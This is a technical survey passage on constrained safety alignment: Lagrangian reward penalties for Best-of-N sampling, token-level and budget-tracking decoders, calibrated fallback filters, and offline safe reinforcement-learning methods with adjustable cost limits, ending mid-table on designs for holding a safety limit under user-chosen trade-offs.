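In Best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ responses to a prompt and a scoring rule picks one. LARA (Lagrangian Reward Augmentation), the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, scores each response by $r-\lambda c$. Suppose the model writes three answers to the warfarin question:

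| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed, with an invented dose change | 3 | 2 | **3** | 1.8 | −1 |
| Plain and correct | 2 | −1 | 2 | **2.6** | 4 |
| Refusal | 0 | −3 | 0 | 1.8 | **6** |

The penalty $\lambda$ must be high enough to avoid selecting the dangerous answer but low enough to avoid selecting the refusal. LARA uses stored scores to find $\lambda$ by minimizing the dual function from the previous section. The average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so a binary search is enough. If the estimated cost at the midpoint of the search range is above the budget $\tau$, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half.

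The experiments used 2,000 calibration prompts with 20 responses each, then Best-of-20 on new prompts. For Llama-3.2-3B, the results at different budgets were:

| Budget τ | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none works | – |

The limit held at every achievable budget. Tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplied $\lambda$ by ten. No $\lambda$ reached −5, because selection can only choose among answers that the model writes.

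In theory, this $\lambda$ is correct for the ideal policy $\pi_\lambda$, which still gives lower-scoring responses some probability. The paper extends the result to Best-of-N, which differs from the ideal policy because it always picks the highest-scoring of its N responses. In the earlier two-answer example, the ideal policy gives the riskier answer 30% of the time at $\lambda=1$. Best-of-20 would give it 99.9% of the time at $\lambda=0.99$ and almost never at $\lambda=1.01$. Real prompts have many possible answers, which smooths out such jumps, but the evidence that Best-of-20 stays within budget comes from the experiments rather than the theorem.

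LARA also sets $\lambda$ conservatively. It recalculates $\lambda$ on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration prompts, which takes about two minutes, and uses the 97.5th percentile. This may explain why the average cost was usually about 0.13 below the budget. The small number of responses per prompt may also contribute, since Huang, Li and colleagues found that using fewer than about 100 responses made $\lambda$ too high.

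The paper proves that the estimate of $\lambda$ improves with more data, but the error bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores. If $r$ and $\lambda c$ both lie between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$, and each prompt has 20 responses, the bound on the error in average cost is more than 300 times the largest possible cost.

### Why the price is less reliable token by token

The same score can steer individual tokens, but without a guarantee even in the ideal case. To match the ideal policy, a decoder would have to weight each token by the average of $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$ over all possible continuations. No one can compute that average exactly, so token-level methods use a simpler score for the partial response.

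Suppose two openings are equally likely, all responses have the same reward, and $\lambda/\beta=1$. Every continuation of opening A has a safety cost of 1. Half the continuations of opening B have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 2. The ideal policy chooses B 61% of the time because it can avoid most of the high-cost continuations later, and its average cost is 0.54. A decoder that looks only at the average cost after each opening scores them equally and chooses B 50% of the time. Its average cost is 0.62, so it would exceed a budget of 0.54 that the ideal policy meets with the same $\lambda$.

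In tests on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, with separate 7-billion-parameter models scoring reward and cost, Best-of-20 at $\lambda=0.6$ gave Llama the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that doesn't retrain the model. It was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. The token-level methods were more harmless than the starting model but less helpful. The best of them, CD-Q, uses a value function. ARGS, which did worse, scores unfinished text with a reward model trained on full responses.

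Safe RLHF still had the best overall balance. Training can make a rare good answer common, whereas Best-of-20 can return one only if it appears among the 20 samples.

### Good enough on the other objectives

LARA uses one price for all prompts. SITAlign, the method in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025), sets new prices at every token. It takes its inspiration from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people pursue a main goal and accept anything good enough on the rest. SITAlign maximizes one reward and requires every other reward to reach a threshold $b_i$:

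$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[V_1(z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[V_i(z)\big]\ge b_i\;\;\text{for } i\ge 2$$

Here $V_i(z)$ is the forecast of the final reward on objective $i$ if the next token is $z$. For each token, the algorithm has four steps:

1. A baseline model proposes 10 candidate tokens.
2. For each candidate, the baseline model writes continuations, and the reward models score the completed responses to give the forecasts $V_i$.
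3. A formula estimates a multiplier $\lambda_i$ for each threshold.
4. SITAlign samples the next token with probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\big((V_1+\sum_{i\ge2}\lambda_iV_i)/\beta\big)$.

Solving for the multipliers exactly at every token would be too slow, so the third step uses a quadratic approximation. The published formula appears to make the multipliers too small. With one threshold and $\beta=1$, it divides the shortfall by the mean square of the forecasts, but a second-order expansion of the dual function shows that the divisor should be their variance. Suppose two equally likely tokens have the same main reward, their harmlessness forecasts are −12 and −18, and the threshold is −13. Dividing by the variance gives $\lambda=0.22$ and raises the average forecast from −15 to −13.25. The published formula gives $\lambda=0.009$ and an average of −14.92.

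The paper's theorems don't guarantee that responses meet the thresholds either. They bound the loss in the Lagrangian, which adds the main reward to $\lambda_i$ times the margin over each threshold. At $\lambda=1$, a policy that falls one point short of the threshold has the same Lagrangian value as a policy that exactly meets it but earns one point less of the main reward.

To choose a threshold for harmlessness, the team had GPT-4 judge responses across a harmlessness reward model's range of −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of responses scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so the team set the threshold at −12. Nearly a tenth of the responses that meet this threshold could still be harmful.

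In the main test, GPT-4 compared each method's answers with those of the baseline model, Zephyr-7B. SITAlign's rate of wins and ties on helpfulness was 22.3% higher than MOD's, which multiplies the experts' next-token probabilities. When the threshold was on humour instead and the baseline model was different, the advantage was about 10%. However, MOD did better on the objectives with thresholds. A lower weight on harmlessness would probably have made MOD more helpful too, so the comparison doesn't show that thresholds give a better trade-off than weights.

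Raising SITAlign's threshold increased harmlessness slightly and then had little further effect. The paper presents this as evidence that a threshold is enough, but multipliers that are too small could produce the same pattern.

### A budget for every response

Instead of limiting the average cost, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each response its own budget and track how much is left. Leaving out a discount factor that is close to 1, the update after each token is

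$$\tau_{t+1}=\tau_t-c_t,\qquad \tau_0=\tau$$

where $c_t$ is the cost of the latest token. If the budget runs out, the response gets a penalty too large for any reward to offset. Suppose $\tau=10$ and the first two passages of an answer cost 4 and 5. A third passage that costs 3 would exceed the budget, however helpful it is, but one that costs 0.5 is still allowed.

The InferenceGuard method uses this rule in a beam search. The model writes 128 continuations of 32 tokens each, and the search keeps the best 32 and extends them. If no continuation is within budget, the search tries again and blocks the failed tokens at the positions where they appeared. An optional critic, a network of about 0.7 billion parameters, uses the model's internal states to predict whether a partial response will finish within budget.

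"Almost surely" means with probability one. The proof uses an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget, so any policy with a positive probability of exceeding it has an infinite average penalty. An optimal policy with a finite average penalty must therefore stay within budget almost surely.

The theorem assumes that such a policy exists and that the system uses it. It also assumes that costs are never negative, since otherwise later text could offset an earlier breach of the limit. In practice, the penalty is finite, and the search examines a limited number of continuations and returns the best one even if they all exceed the limit. Most of the average costs that Ji and colleagues report are negative, so the cost model's raw output doesn't satisfy the second assumption.

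The results on Alpaca-7B, with a budget of 10, show the gap between the theorem and the search:

| Method | Responses within budget | Average reward | Seconds per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 29.5% | 6.15 | 1.1 |
| Best-of-500, λ = 10 | 54.0% | 5.51 | 145 |
| Beam search with budget tracking | 58.9% | 8.29 | 39 |
| InferenceGuard | 88.1% | 7.08 | 65 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 6.81 | 71 |

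A limit on average cost can mislead, as the second and last rows show. Best-of-500 had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard with the critic (−1.44 against −1.01), but far more of its responses exceeded the budget. The multiplier was set by hand, so this comparison doesn't test LARA's calibration.

Beam search with budget tracking raises the share of responses within budget from 29.5% to 58.9%, nearly half of the total improvement. It uses the same budget and number of continuations as InferenceGuard, so the further rise to 88.1% comes from retrying with the failed tokens blocked. The critic adds another 3 percentage points.

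Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, kept 75.9% of responses within budget without intervention and 100% with InferenceGuard and the critic. The same cost model guided the search and scored the results, so these figures measure how well the search keeps that model's scores within budget. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks to future work.

### Replacing an answer after it is written

It takes less compute to let the model answer once and then check the result. *MultiRisk* (Joshi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the answer against several scores in a fixed order of priority, such as violence first, then privacy, then uncertainty. The first score to exceed its threshold triggers a fallback, such as a refusal or a warning that the answer is uncertain. If none does, the user gets the original answer.

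Their algorithm, also called MultiRisk, sets the thresholds using calibration data. With one score $S$, it chooses the lowest threshold $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{n}v_k\,\mathbf{1}[S_k>t]+v_{\max}\Big)\le b$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration examples, $v_k$ is the cost of using the fallback on example $k$, $v_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost, and $b$ is the budget. The $v_{\max}$ term stands in for the new prompt, whose cost isn't yet known.

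Suppose each refusal counts as a loss of 1, there are 100 calibration examples, and the budget for expected loss is 0.1. The simplest approach allows 10 of the 100 scores to exceed the threshold. A new score then has an 11 in 101 chance of exceeding it, or 10.9%, which is over budget. The corrected formula allows only 9, which lowers the chance to 9.9%. With several scores, MultiRisk repeats this calculation in order of priority and tightens the budgets slightly to allow for errors in the earlier thresholds.

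These budgets limit how often the system falls back to a refusal, weighted by the penalty for each refusal, but they don't limit how much harm passes the filters. In the example, a budget of 0.1 means that the system refuses at most 10% of the time on average, even if 30% of the answers are harmful. Limiting the harm that passes would require a constraint on the answers the system lets through.

Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk on Alpaca-7B's answers to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, with 500 examples for calibration and 500 for testing. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 gave each answer two scores for different types of harm, and a third score measured the model's uncertainty. Any score over its threshold led to a refusal. Across 10 random splits of the data, the average penalty for each type of refusal stayed close to its set limit. MultiRisk also did better on its objective than Learn then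 Test, an earlier calibration method. But that objective measures how unhelpful the answers that pass are, so the result doesn't show that fewer harmful answers got through.

### Computation and guarantees

| Method | What the limit covers | What the theory guarantees | Main work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARA | Average cost over prompts | The ideal policy meets the limit | 20 full responses |
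| SITAlign | Average forecast at each token | A bound on the Lagrangian gap | Continuations of 10 candidates at every token |
| InferenceGuard | Total cost of each response | An optimal policy with a finite penalty never exceeds the limit | 128 continuations per 32-token block, plus retries |
| MultiRisk | Average cost of each fallback | The limit holds on average for prompts like those used in calibration | One response and its scores |

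SITAlign needs at least 1,000 sampled continuations for a 100-token answer, and more if it averages several per candidate. Best-of-20 produces about 20 times as much text as ordinary generation, but it can produce the responses in parallel.

Extra samples don't always improve the result, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026), the best value of $N$ was 8 in one simulation. For Qwen3.5-4B on a set of maths problems, the best value was 1, so any selection by the reward model made the answers worse. With LARA, a developer can't simply reduce $N$, because $\lambda$ would no longer suit the smaller pool. The LARA paper advises using at least as many responses per prompt as in calibration.

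### When users ask different questions

MultiRisk's guarantee assumes that the new prompt and the calibration prompts are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. This assumption holds if all the prompts are drawn independently from the same source, but fails if a filter calibrated on ordinary health questions is then used on jailbreaks.

LARA has the same weakness. Suppose the selected responses have an average cost of −5 on ordinary prompts and 3 on attacks, and 1% of the calibration prompts are attacks. The average is −4.92, which is within a limit of −4. If 20% of users' prompts are attacks, the average rises to −3.4, which is over the limit.

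Resampling the calibration prompts offers little protection here. A resample of 2,000 prompts would usually contain 11 to 29 attacks, but a set that matched users' prompts would contain 400. The 97.5th percentile allows for chance variation within the calibration set but not for a change in what people ask. The LARA paper describes resampling as a practical safeguard and doesn't analyse it theoretically.

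More attacks would probably cause MultiRisk to exceed its refusal budget, which breaks the guarantee but errs on the side of caution. Attacks that fool the safety classifier are more dangerous because they lower its score and let the harmful answer through.

InferenceGuard and SITAlign are less exposed because they check costs or forecasts for each prompt, but they still depend on learned scores. InferenceGuard's critic learned from responses to a particular set of prompts, and SITAlign's threshold of −12 came from one model's answers to one dataset. Either could be wrong for unfamiliar prompts.

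### Judges that merge helpfulness and harmlessness

Testing a safety limit also requires a judge that can distinguish harm from poor quality. In the LARA experiments, dedicated reward and cost models scored the answers, and GPT-4o mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for harmlessness. GPT-4o mini also rated Safe RLHF best overall, but its ratings of the Best-of-20 answers barely changed as $\lambda$ went from 0 to 2, while the reward and cost models' scores changed a lot.

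Across all methods and values of $\lambda$, GPT-4o mini's helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the dedicated models. This suggests that both of GPT-4o mini's ratings partly reflect overall quality. Suppose a dangerous answer deserves 9 for helpfulness and 2 for harmlessness, and a refusal deserves 2 and 9. A judge that blends the two qualities might give each answer about 5.5 on both scales, so replacing one answer with the other would barely change the scores.

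*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* therefore recommends the dedicated models for testing the trade-off. Their low correlation shows that they measure different things, but not that they measure harm correctly. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model marked many safe answers as unsafe. A higher $\lambda$ might improve the cost model's score with little change that a reader would notice, which would also explain GPT-4o mini's flat ratings. Separate human ratings of helpfulness and harm at each value of $\lambda$ could distinguish between these explanations.

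The problem also affects the evidence for SITAlign, because GPT-4 both helped set its harmlessness threshold and judged its results. If GPT-4 tends to rate helpful answers as harmless, the threshold could be too lenient and the test might not reveal this.

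## Adjustable policies with cost limits in offline reinforcement learning

With a simulator, researchers don't need a learned judge of safety. When a simulated car crosses a boundary, the program records a cost of 1, and the total is exact. The position paper on inference-time control brings together three lines of research, two of which rely on tests in simulators. In offline reinforcement learning, a policy learns from logged runs, called trajectories, which record the robot's state, action, reward and cost at each step. Researchers then let the policy control the simulated robot and measure its total reward and cost.

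### Adjustable trade-offs from a fixed log

Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023) built the D4MORL benchmark in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL*. It has 1.8 million trajectories of simulated robots with two or three competing objectives, such as speed and saving energy. Each trajectory includes the preference weights of the policy that produced it. The expert trajectories come directly from well-trained policies. The amateur trajectories come from the same policies, but with actions randomly disturbed at a fixed probability of 65%.

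Their method, Pareto-Efficient Decision Agents (PEDA), trains one network to predict the logged action from the state, the weights and a target return, which is the reward still to be earned on each objective. As in Rewards-in-Context, the targets cannot all be set to their maximum, because no robot can earn the maximum on every objective at once. PEDA therefore learns from the log which returns go with which weights. When Zhu and colleagues supplied the weights as a separate input, the network's predictions tended not to depend on them, so the researchers attached the weights to every other input.

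TORA, the method from Li and colleagues, never sees preference weights during training. It works as follows:

1. Train a diffusion planner on the whole log. The planner starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible sequence of future states remains.
2. Draw pairs of trajectory segments and, for each objective, label the segment with the higher total reward as preferred.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the planner per objective on these labels with DPO.
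4. At the moment of use, run all the planners at each denoising step and add up their outputs, multiplied by the user's weights.
5. Use another network to work out the actions that lead from one planned state to the next.

The fourth step uses the same identity as multi-objective decoding (MOD), which adds the experts' log-probabilities in proportion to the weights. Denoising follows the gradient of a log-probability, and the gradient of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the gradients. Adding the outputs is still an approximation, much like MOD's token-by-token rule, because the identity holds for clean trajectories and denoising mostly deals with noisy ones. The probability of a noisy trajectory is an average over many clean ones, and an average of products is not the product of the averages.

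On the expert logs, TORA loses little hypervolume by training without weights. The PEDA columns give results for PEDA's simpler network, which performed best overall.

| Task | Logged policies | PEDA | PEDA without weights | TORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (millions) | 6.32 | 6.41 | 5.52 | 6.21 |
| HalfCheetah (millions) | 5.79 | 5.78 | 4.19 | 5.71 |
| Swimmer (tens of thousands) | 3.25 | 3.24 | 3.19 | 3.17 |
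| Walker2d (millions) | 5.21 | 5.14 | 5.10 | 5.16 |

On the amateur logs, PEDA's simpler network beat the logged policies on three of six tasks, so it can do better than the behaviour it imitates. It did clearly worse than them on both versions of Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot. *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported higher hypervolumes than PEDA's on the amateur logs.

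Li and colleagues also tested TORA on six safety tasks, with one planner for reward and one for low cost. They tried a range of weights in the simulator and kept those that earned the most reward within the cost limit. TORA met the limit on all six tasks, but this shows only that suitable weights exist. Finding them took trial runs, which offline training is supposed to avoid.

### The cost limit as an input

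Most safety tests use DSRL, a benchmark with logs for 38 tasks: 21 in SafetyGym, 8 in BulletGym and 9 in the driving simulator MetaDrive. Researchers divide a policy's average cost by the limit, so a result above 1 means the policy exceeds the limit.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wanted a policy whose cost limit could change after training. Methods that learn a multiplier $\lambda$ need a fixed limit and are sensitive to errors in the estimated cost. Overestimating every policy's reward by the same amount doesn't change which policy looks best, but slightly underestimating cost can make an unsafe policy look safe.

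The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts each action from recent states and actions, along with two targets: the reward still to be earned and the cost still allowed. If the reward target starts at 80 and the cost target at 10, and the first step has a reward of 5 and a cost of 2, the next targets are 75 and 8.

The reward and cost targets can conflict. Suppose the best logged trajectory with a cost of at most 10 earned a reward of 60. If a user asks for a reward of 80 at a cost of 10, no logged trajectory meets both targets, and the policy might reach 80 by exceeding the cost limit. CDT adds a copy of the best safe trajectory to the training data, relabelled with the targets 80 and 10. This teaches the policy to stay within the cost limit when the targets conflict, even if it falls short of the requested reward.

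Liu and colleagues tested this on five tasks with a limit of 10:

| Method | Average reward | Average cost ÷ limit | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 83.0 | 0.72 | 5 |
| CDT without relabelling | 85.0 | 1.54 | 0 |
| Cost target added, no other changes | 86.4 | 4.42 | 0 |
| Imitating safe trajectories only | 71.0 | 0.39 | 5 |

The model in the third row received the limit as an input but exceeded it on every task. Fine-tuning a language model on prompts that state a safety limit may therefore not keep it within that limit.

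CDT's actual cost also followed the target cost when Liu and colleagues changed the target. For targets above the highest logged cost, the actual cost levelled off below the target. Looser limits are easier to meet because a policy can stay as cautious as before. A limit below the lowest logged cost would require behaviour that isn't in the log, and Liu and colleagues aimed only to meet limits within the logged range.

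### How often policies break a strict limit

In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) held several methods to a limit of 10 on all 38 tasks. That is the tightest standard limit for BulletGym and MetaDrive, but half the tightest standard limit of 20 for SafetyGym. Besides CDT and their own method, SDGD, the methods included CCAC, which gives the limit to both the policy and its value functions, and CAPS, which switches between several trained policies.

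| Method | SafetyGym tasks within limit (of 21) | Other tasks within limit (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | 5 | 11 |
| CCAC | 6 | 14 |
| CAPS | 10 | 11 |
| SDGD | 20 | 16 |

CDT therefore broke the limit on 22 of 38 tasks, and some violations were large. On the CarButton2 task, CDT's cost was 13 times the limit and CCAC's was 35 times. CAPS passed 21 tasks here, while *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced CAPS, reported 34. The stricter limit probably explains part of the difference, though a competing team ran the second test. Some logged costs may also be 10 or lower, so these results are about strict limits rather than limits outside the data.

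SDGD treats the limit and the reward differently. It aims to draw trajectories from

$$p(y\mid\tau)\;\propto\;p_{\text{log}}(y)\;\mathbf{1}[C(y)\le\tau]\;\exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $R$ and $C$ are total reward and cost. The middle factor is 0 for any trajectory over the limit, so no reward can outweigh a violation. The trained planner only approximates this cutoff. It learns to plan both with and without the limit as an input, then exaggerates the difference between the two.

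A learned reward predictor steers the plan toward higher reward. This can also raise the plan's cost, because high reward and high cost often occur together in the logs. Chen and colleagues therefore lower the training reward of any trajectory that incurs a cost in its first few steps, so that it ranks below every trajectory without such early costs.

When the roles were swapped and a learned cost predictor enforced the limit, the policy exceeded it on all five tasks tested. Predicted cost had a low and unstable correlation with true cost on several tasks. SDGD also stayed within a limit that changed from 1 to 3 to 10 during a single run.

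*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces RCDT, another successor to CDT. RCDT brings back the multiplier, as an automatically adjusted weight on a cost penalty, and still uses one policy for several cost limits.

### Spending a budget when outcomes are uncertain

*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) makes the remaining cost budget part of the state. Its method, BCRL, first learns $Q(s,a)$ from logged data. This is the lowest expected future cost after action $a$ in state $s$, ignoring reward. BCRL then trains the policy on logged actions, each paired with a random budget of at least $Q(s,a)$, so the policy learns to choose only actions whose lowest expected future cost is within the remaining budget.

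Subtracting each cost from the budget is enough when actions have predictable results, but chance complicates this. Suppose the budget is 5 and an action costs 1. Half the time it leads to a state with an unavoidable future cost of 2, and half the time to one with an unavoidable cost of 6. The expected total is 5, so BCRL allows the action. Simple subtraction leaves a budget of 4, and in the unlucky state no action fits. BCRL instead uses the update (leaving out discounting)

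$$\tau_{t+1}=V(s_{t+1})+\tau_t-Q(s_t,a_t)$$

where $V(s)$ is the lowest expected future cost from state $s$. The new budget is 2 in the lucky case and 6 in the unlucky one. An affordable action always exists, and the average total cost stays at 5. The guarantee covers only this average, since the unlucky run costs 7. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) separates such limits on expected cost from the stricter requirement that every state be safe.

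At the standard limits, BCRL stayed within the limit on all 28 tasks listed in the main results. CAPS exceeded it on 3, CCAC on 9 and CDT on 12. Each result is an average across three limits, so staying well under a loose limit can hide a violation of a tight one.

Brahmanage and Kumar also trained policies on records of real ships in the Singapore Strait. BCRL completed the task 88% of the time, compared with 73% for CAPS. BCRL's rate of close encounters was 0.26, slightly below the recorded ships' 0.30. CCAC had the lowest rate, 0.11, but never completed the task. It would still score well on a test that measured only safety, as would a chatbot that refuses everything.

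### Learning from safety labels without a cost model

Most of these methods need a reward and a cost for every logged step. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, instead use comparisons of two trajectory segments and a label marking each segment as safe or unsafe, which is the kind of data available for language models. Their method, PreSA, does not fit a reward model or a cost model.

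For comparisons, PreSA uses a loss similar to DPO's, with the score $s(y)$ summed over a segment's steps. The safety labels supply a constraint on the same scores:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(l\,(s(y)-z)\big)\big]\ge\delta$$

Here $l$ is +1 for a safe segment and −1 for an unsafe one, $z$ is the average score, and $\delta$ is the required level of agreement with the labels. A multiplier balances the constraint against the comparisons during training.

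Gong and colleagues generated 10,000 comparisons from the DSRL logs. PreSA met the cost limit on 14 of the 17 tasks in their main table. A version of Safe RLHF that learned reward and cost models and then trained CDT met the limit on 4, though it often earned more reward. Imitating the safe trajectories, with access to the true costs, met the limit on 13.

In a test with human feedback on two driving tasks, evaluators judged 85% of PreSA's behaviour safe, compared with 63% for the Safe RLHF version. A policy trained on a single overall preference reached 77%, which supports collecting safety judgements separately. The evaluators saw only ten trajectories per method from each of three training runs.

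PreSA's $\delta$ is not an adjustable safety budget, because the cost limit is built into the labels. A user who wanted a different limit would need new labels and a new policy. Raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost on one task from 2.21 to 0.72 times the limit, but left the limit unchanged. The constraint applies to logged segments. Gong and colleagues prove that it generalizes to new segments from the same source, but the trained policy may reach states that the source rarely contains.

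### Adjustable objectives and limits together

*Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) defines the safe Pareto front as the set of policies that meet all the cost limits and that no other policy meeting them improves on. Its method improves the objectives when all the limits are met, and otherwise reduces a cost that exceeds its limit. The method learns by trial and error, with limits set in advance.

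*An Offline Adaptation Framework for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* works from fixed logs and lets both the objective weights and the cost limit vary. Its method, PDOA, treats low cost as one more objective. This works because the Lagrange multiplier turns the limit into a weight on cost. For example, if two objectives are weighted 0.5 each and the multiplier is 1, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives 0.25 for each objective and 0.5 for cost.

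PDOA first trains a policy that accepts any such weights. The user then supplies a few demonstrations instead of numerical weights. PDOA searches for the weights under which its policy would probably have taken the demonstrated actions, and fits a normal distribution to the plausible values. To be cautious about cost, it discards the lowest 30% of plausible cost weights and averages the rest, which raises the estimated cost weight by about half a standard deviation.

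However, limits and weights do not correspond exactly. In the earlier example with two possible answers, both have the same value of $r-\lambda c$ at $\lambda=1$. Without a KL penalty, every mixture of them also has the same value, but only mixtures with at most 30% of the riskier answer meet the limit.

The most relevant experiment used four simulated robots, each with two objectives and a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. For each combination of objective weights and one of six safety budgets, PDOA received 128 logged steps from two trajectories. The researchers recorded the highest cost across all the weights for each budget, so that low costs at some weights could not mask high costs at others. In most environments, PDOA came close to the best results found by trying all the weights, with few violations. Two competing methods that also learned from demonstrations responded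 only weakly to changes in the budget.

In separate tests with a single objective, PDOA nearly matched CDT, which was given the cost limits. A more conservative cost weight reduced violations further. A version built on PEDA did poorly because it needed accurate target returns, which were hard to predict from logs with many poor trajectories.

### What carries over to language models

CDT's relabelling transfers most directly to language models. A developer could pair a request for maximum detail and zero harm with the most detailed safe answer in the dataset. This would give the model an example of what to do when the two targets conflict, which Rewards-in-Context does not provide.

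Budget tracking is simpler for text than for robots. Adding a token to a response has only one possible result, so a method can subtract costs from the budget exactly, as InferenceGuard already does. The result is no longer certain when a user replies or a tool returns output. Gong and colleagues note that researchers usually treat a chatbot's response as a single decision, whereas errors in a robot's rewards and costs build up over many steps. A language model that uses tools over a long session is more like the robot in this respect.

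The violation counts are harder to transfer to language models because they rely on exact costs. A language model's costs are estimated by another model, and SDGD's results suggest that learned cost estimates can be unreliable even in a simulator. Good data coverage is also much harder to achieve for language models, because a response can be any text, while a robot's action is a short list of motor commands and a log can cover the useful ones fairly well.

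The logs are unusually well suited to adjustable policies. D4MORL's data came from between about 70 and 2,445 trained policies per task, each trained for its own weighting of the objectives. For the speed-limit experiment, the researchers trained a policy for each weighting and varied the limit during training. Building an equivalent dataset for a language model would mean training many models at different settings, which an adjustable model is supposed to avoid.

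## Holding a safety limit while the user changes the trade-off

PDOA adapted to both the objective weights and the safety budget in simulated robots. For every $w$, a language model that did the same would have to maximize the weighted reward minus the KL penalty while keeping its average cost at or below $\tau$.

Li, Ju and Shroff state the problem in nearly this form, with weights on the objectives that users may trade off and a threshold for each objective that they may not. The weights appear only in the quantity to maximize, so changing them can change which permitted policy is best but not which policies are permitted.

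The best policy has the same form as in Safe RLHF, with the weighted sum in place of the single reward:

$$\pi_w(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)-\lambda(w)\,c(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The multiplier $\lambda(w)$ is zero if the policy stays within the budget without a penalty. Otherwise, it is the value at which the average cost equals $\tau$. It depends on $w$ because the weights change the average cost the policy would have without a penalty.

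### How the penalty changes with the weights

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give three answers to the warfarin question, with $\beta=1$ and $\tau=0.2$.

| Answer | Detail | Brevity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: very detailed, with an invented dose change | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B: fairly detailed and correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C: short and correct | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Only A has a cost, so the average cost is A's probability, and the budget allows A 20% of the time. (A real budget would be much lower.) At equal weights, the probabilities of A, B and C are proportional to $e^{1-\lambda}$, $e^{0.5}$ and $e^{1}$. A's share is 20% when $e^{1-\lambda}=(e^{0.5}+e)/4=1.09$, which gives $\lambda=0.91$. The same calculation at other weights gives:

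| Weight on detail | Cost with no penalty | λ needed | Cost if λ stays at 0.91 | Cost if λ stays at 2.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| 0.75 | 0.54 | 1.56 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 2.07 | 0.44 | 0.20 |

If an operator calibrates the penalty at equal weights and then lets a doctor ask for maximum detail, the operator gets A 44% of the time, over twice the limit. Meeting the limit at that setting requires $\lambda=2.07$, while a user who wants only brevity needs no penalty.

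Using 2.07 at every setting keeps the cost within the limit, but it reduces the expected detail at equal weights from 0.70 to 0.50. All of the lost detail comes from A, so a hospital might welcome the loss. The loss is a disadvantage only if harm up to $\tau$ is actually acceptable. A real cost model also marks some good answers as harmful, and the extra penalty would suppress those too.

For two objectives, differentiating the condition $\mathbb{E}[c]=\tau$ shows how fast the penalty has to change with the weight $w$ on the first objective:

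$$\frac{d\lambda}{dw}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r_1-r_2,\;c)}{\mathrm{Var}(c)}$$

The covariance and variance are calculated across the policy's own responses to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. In the example, the slope at equal weights is 2.9, so raising the weight on detail from 0.5 to 0.6 raises $\lambda$ by almost 0.3. If detail and harm were unrelated at every setting, the slope would be zero and the same penalty would work for all users. A developer can estimate the covariance from scored responses before building a more complex system.

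Training an ordinary adjustable model and then withdrawing the settings that break the limit generally misses part of the safe Pareto front. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) explains that this happens because a policy can be the best of the safe ones even though an unsafe policy beats it. In the example, A is more detailed than B and equally brief, so without a KL penalty the unconstrained front contains only mixtures of A and C. Withdrawing the mixtures with more than 20% of A leaves an average detail of at most 0.4. A policy that gives A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time meets the same limit with an average detail of 1.2.

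### Six designs

| Design | Guarantee for an ideal policy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness as one more weight | None | None |
| Minimum weight on harmlessness | A minimum penalty, but no limit on cost | A narrower range of trade-offs |
| Largest λ used at every setting | Average cost within τ | Excess caution at most settings |
| λ recomputed for each w | Average cost within τ, with the best reward the limit allows | A new calculation for each setting |
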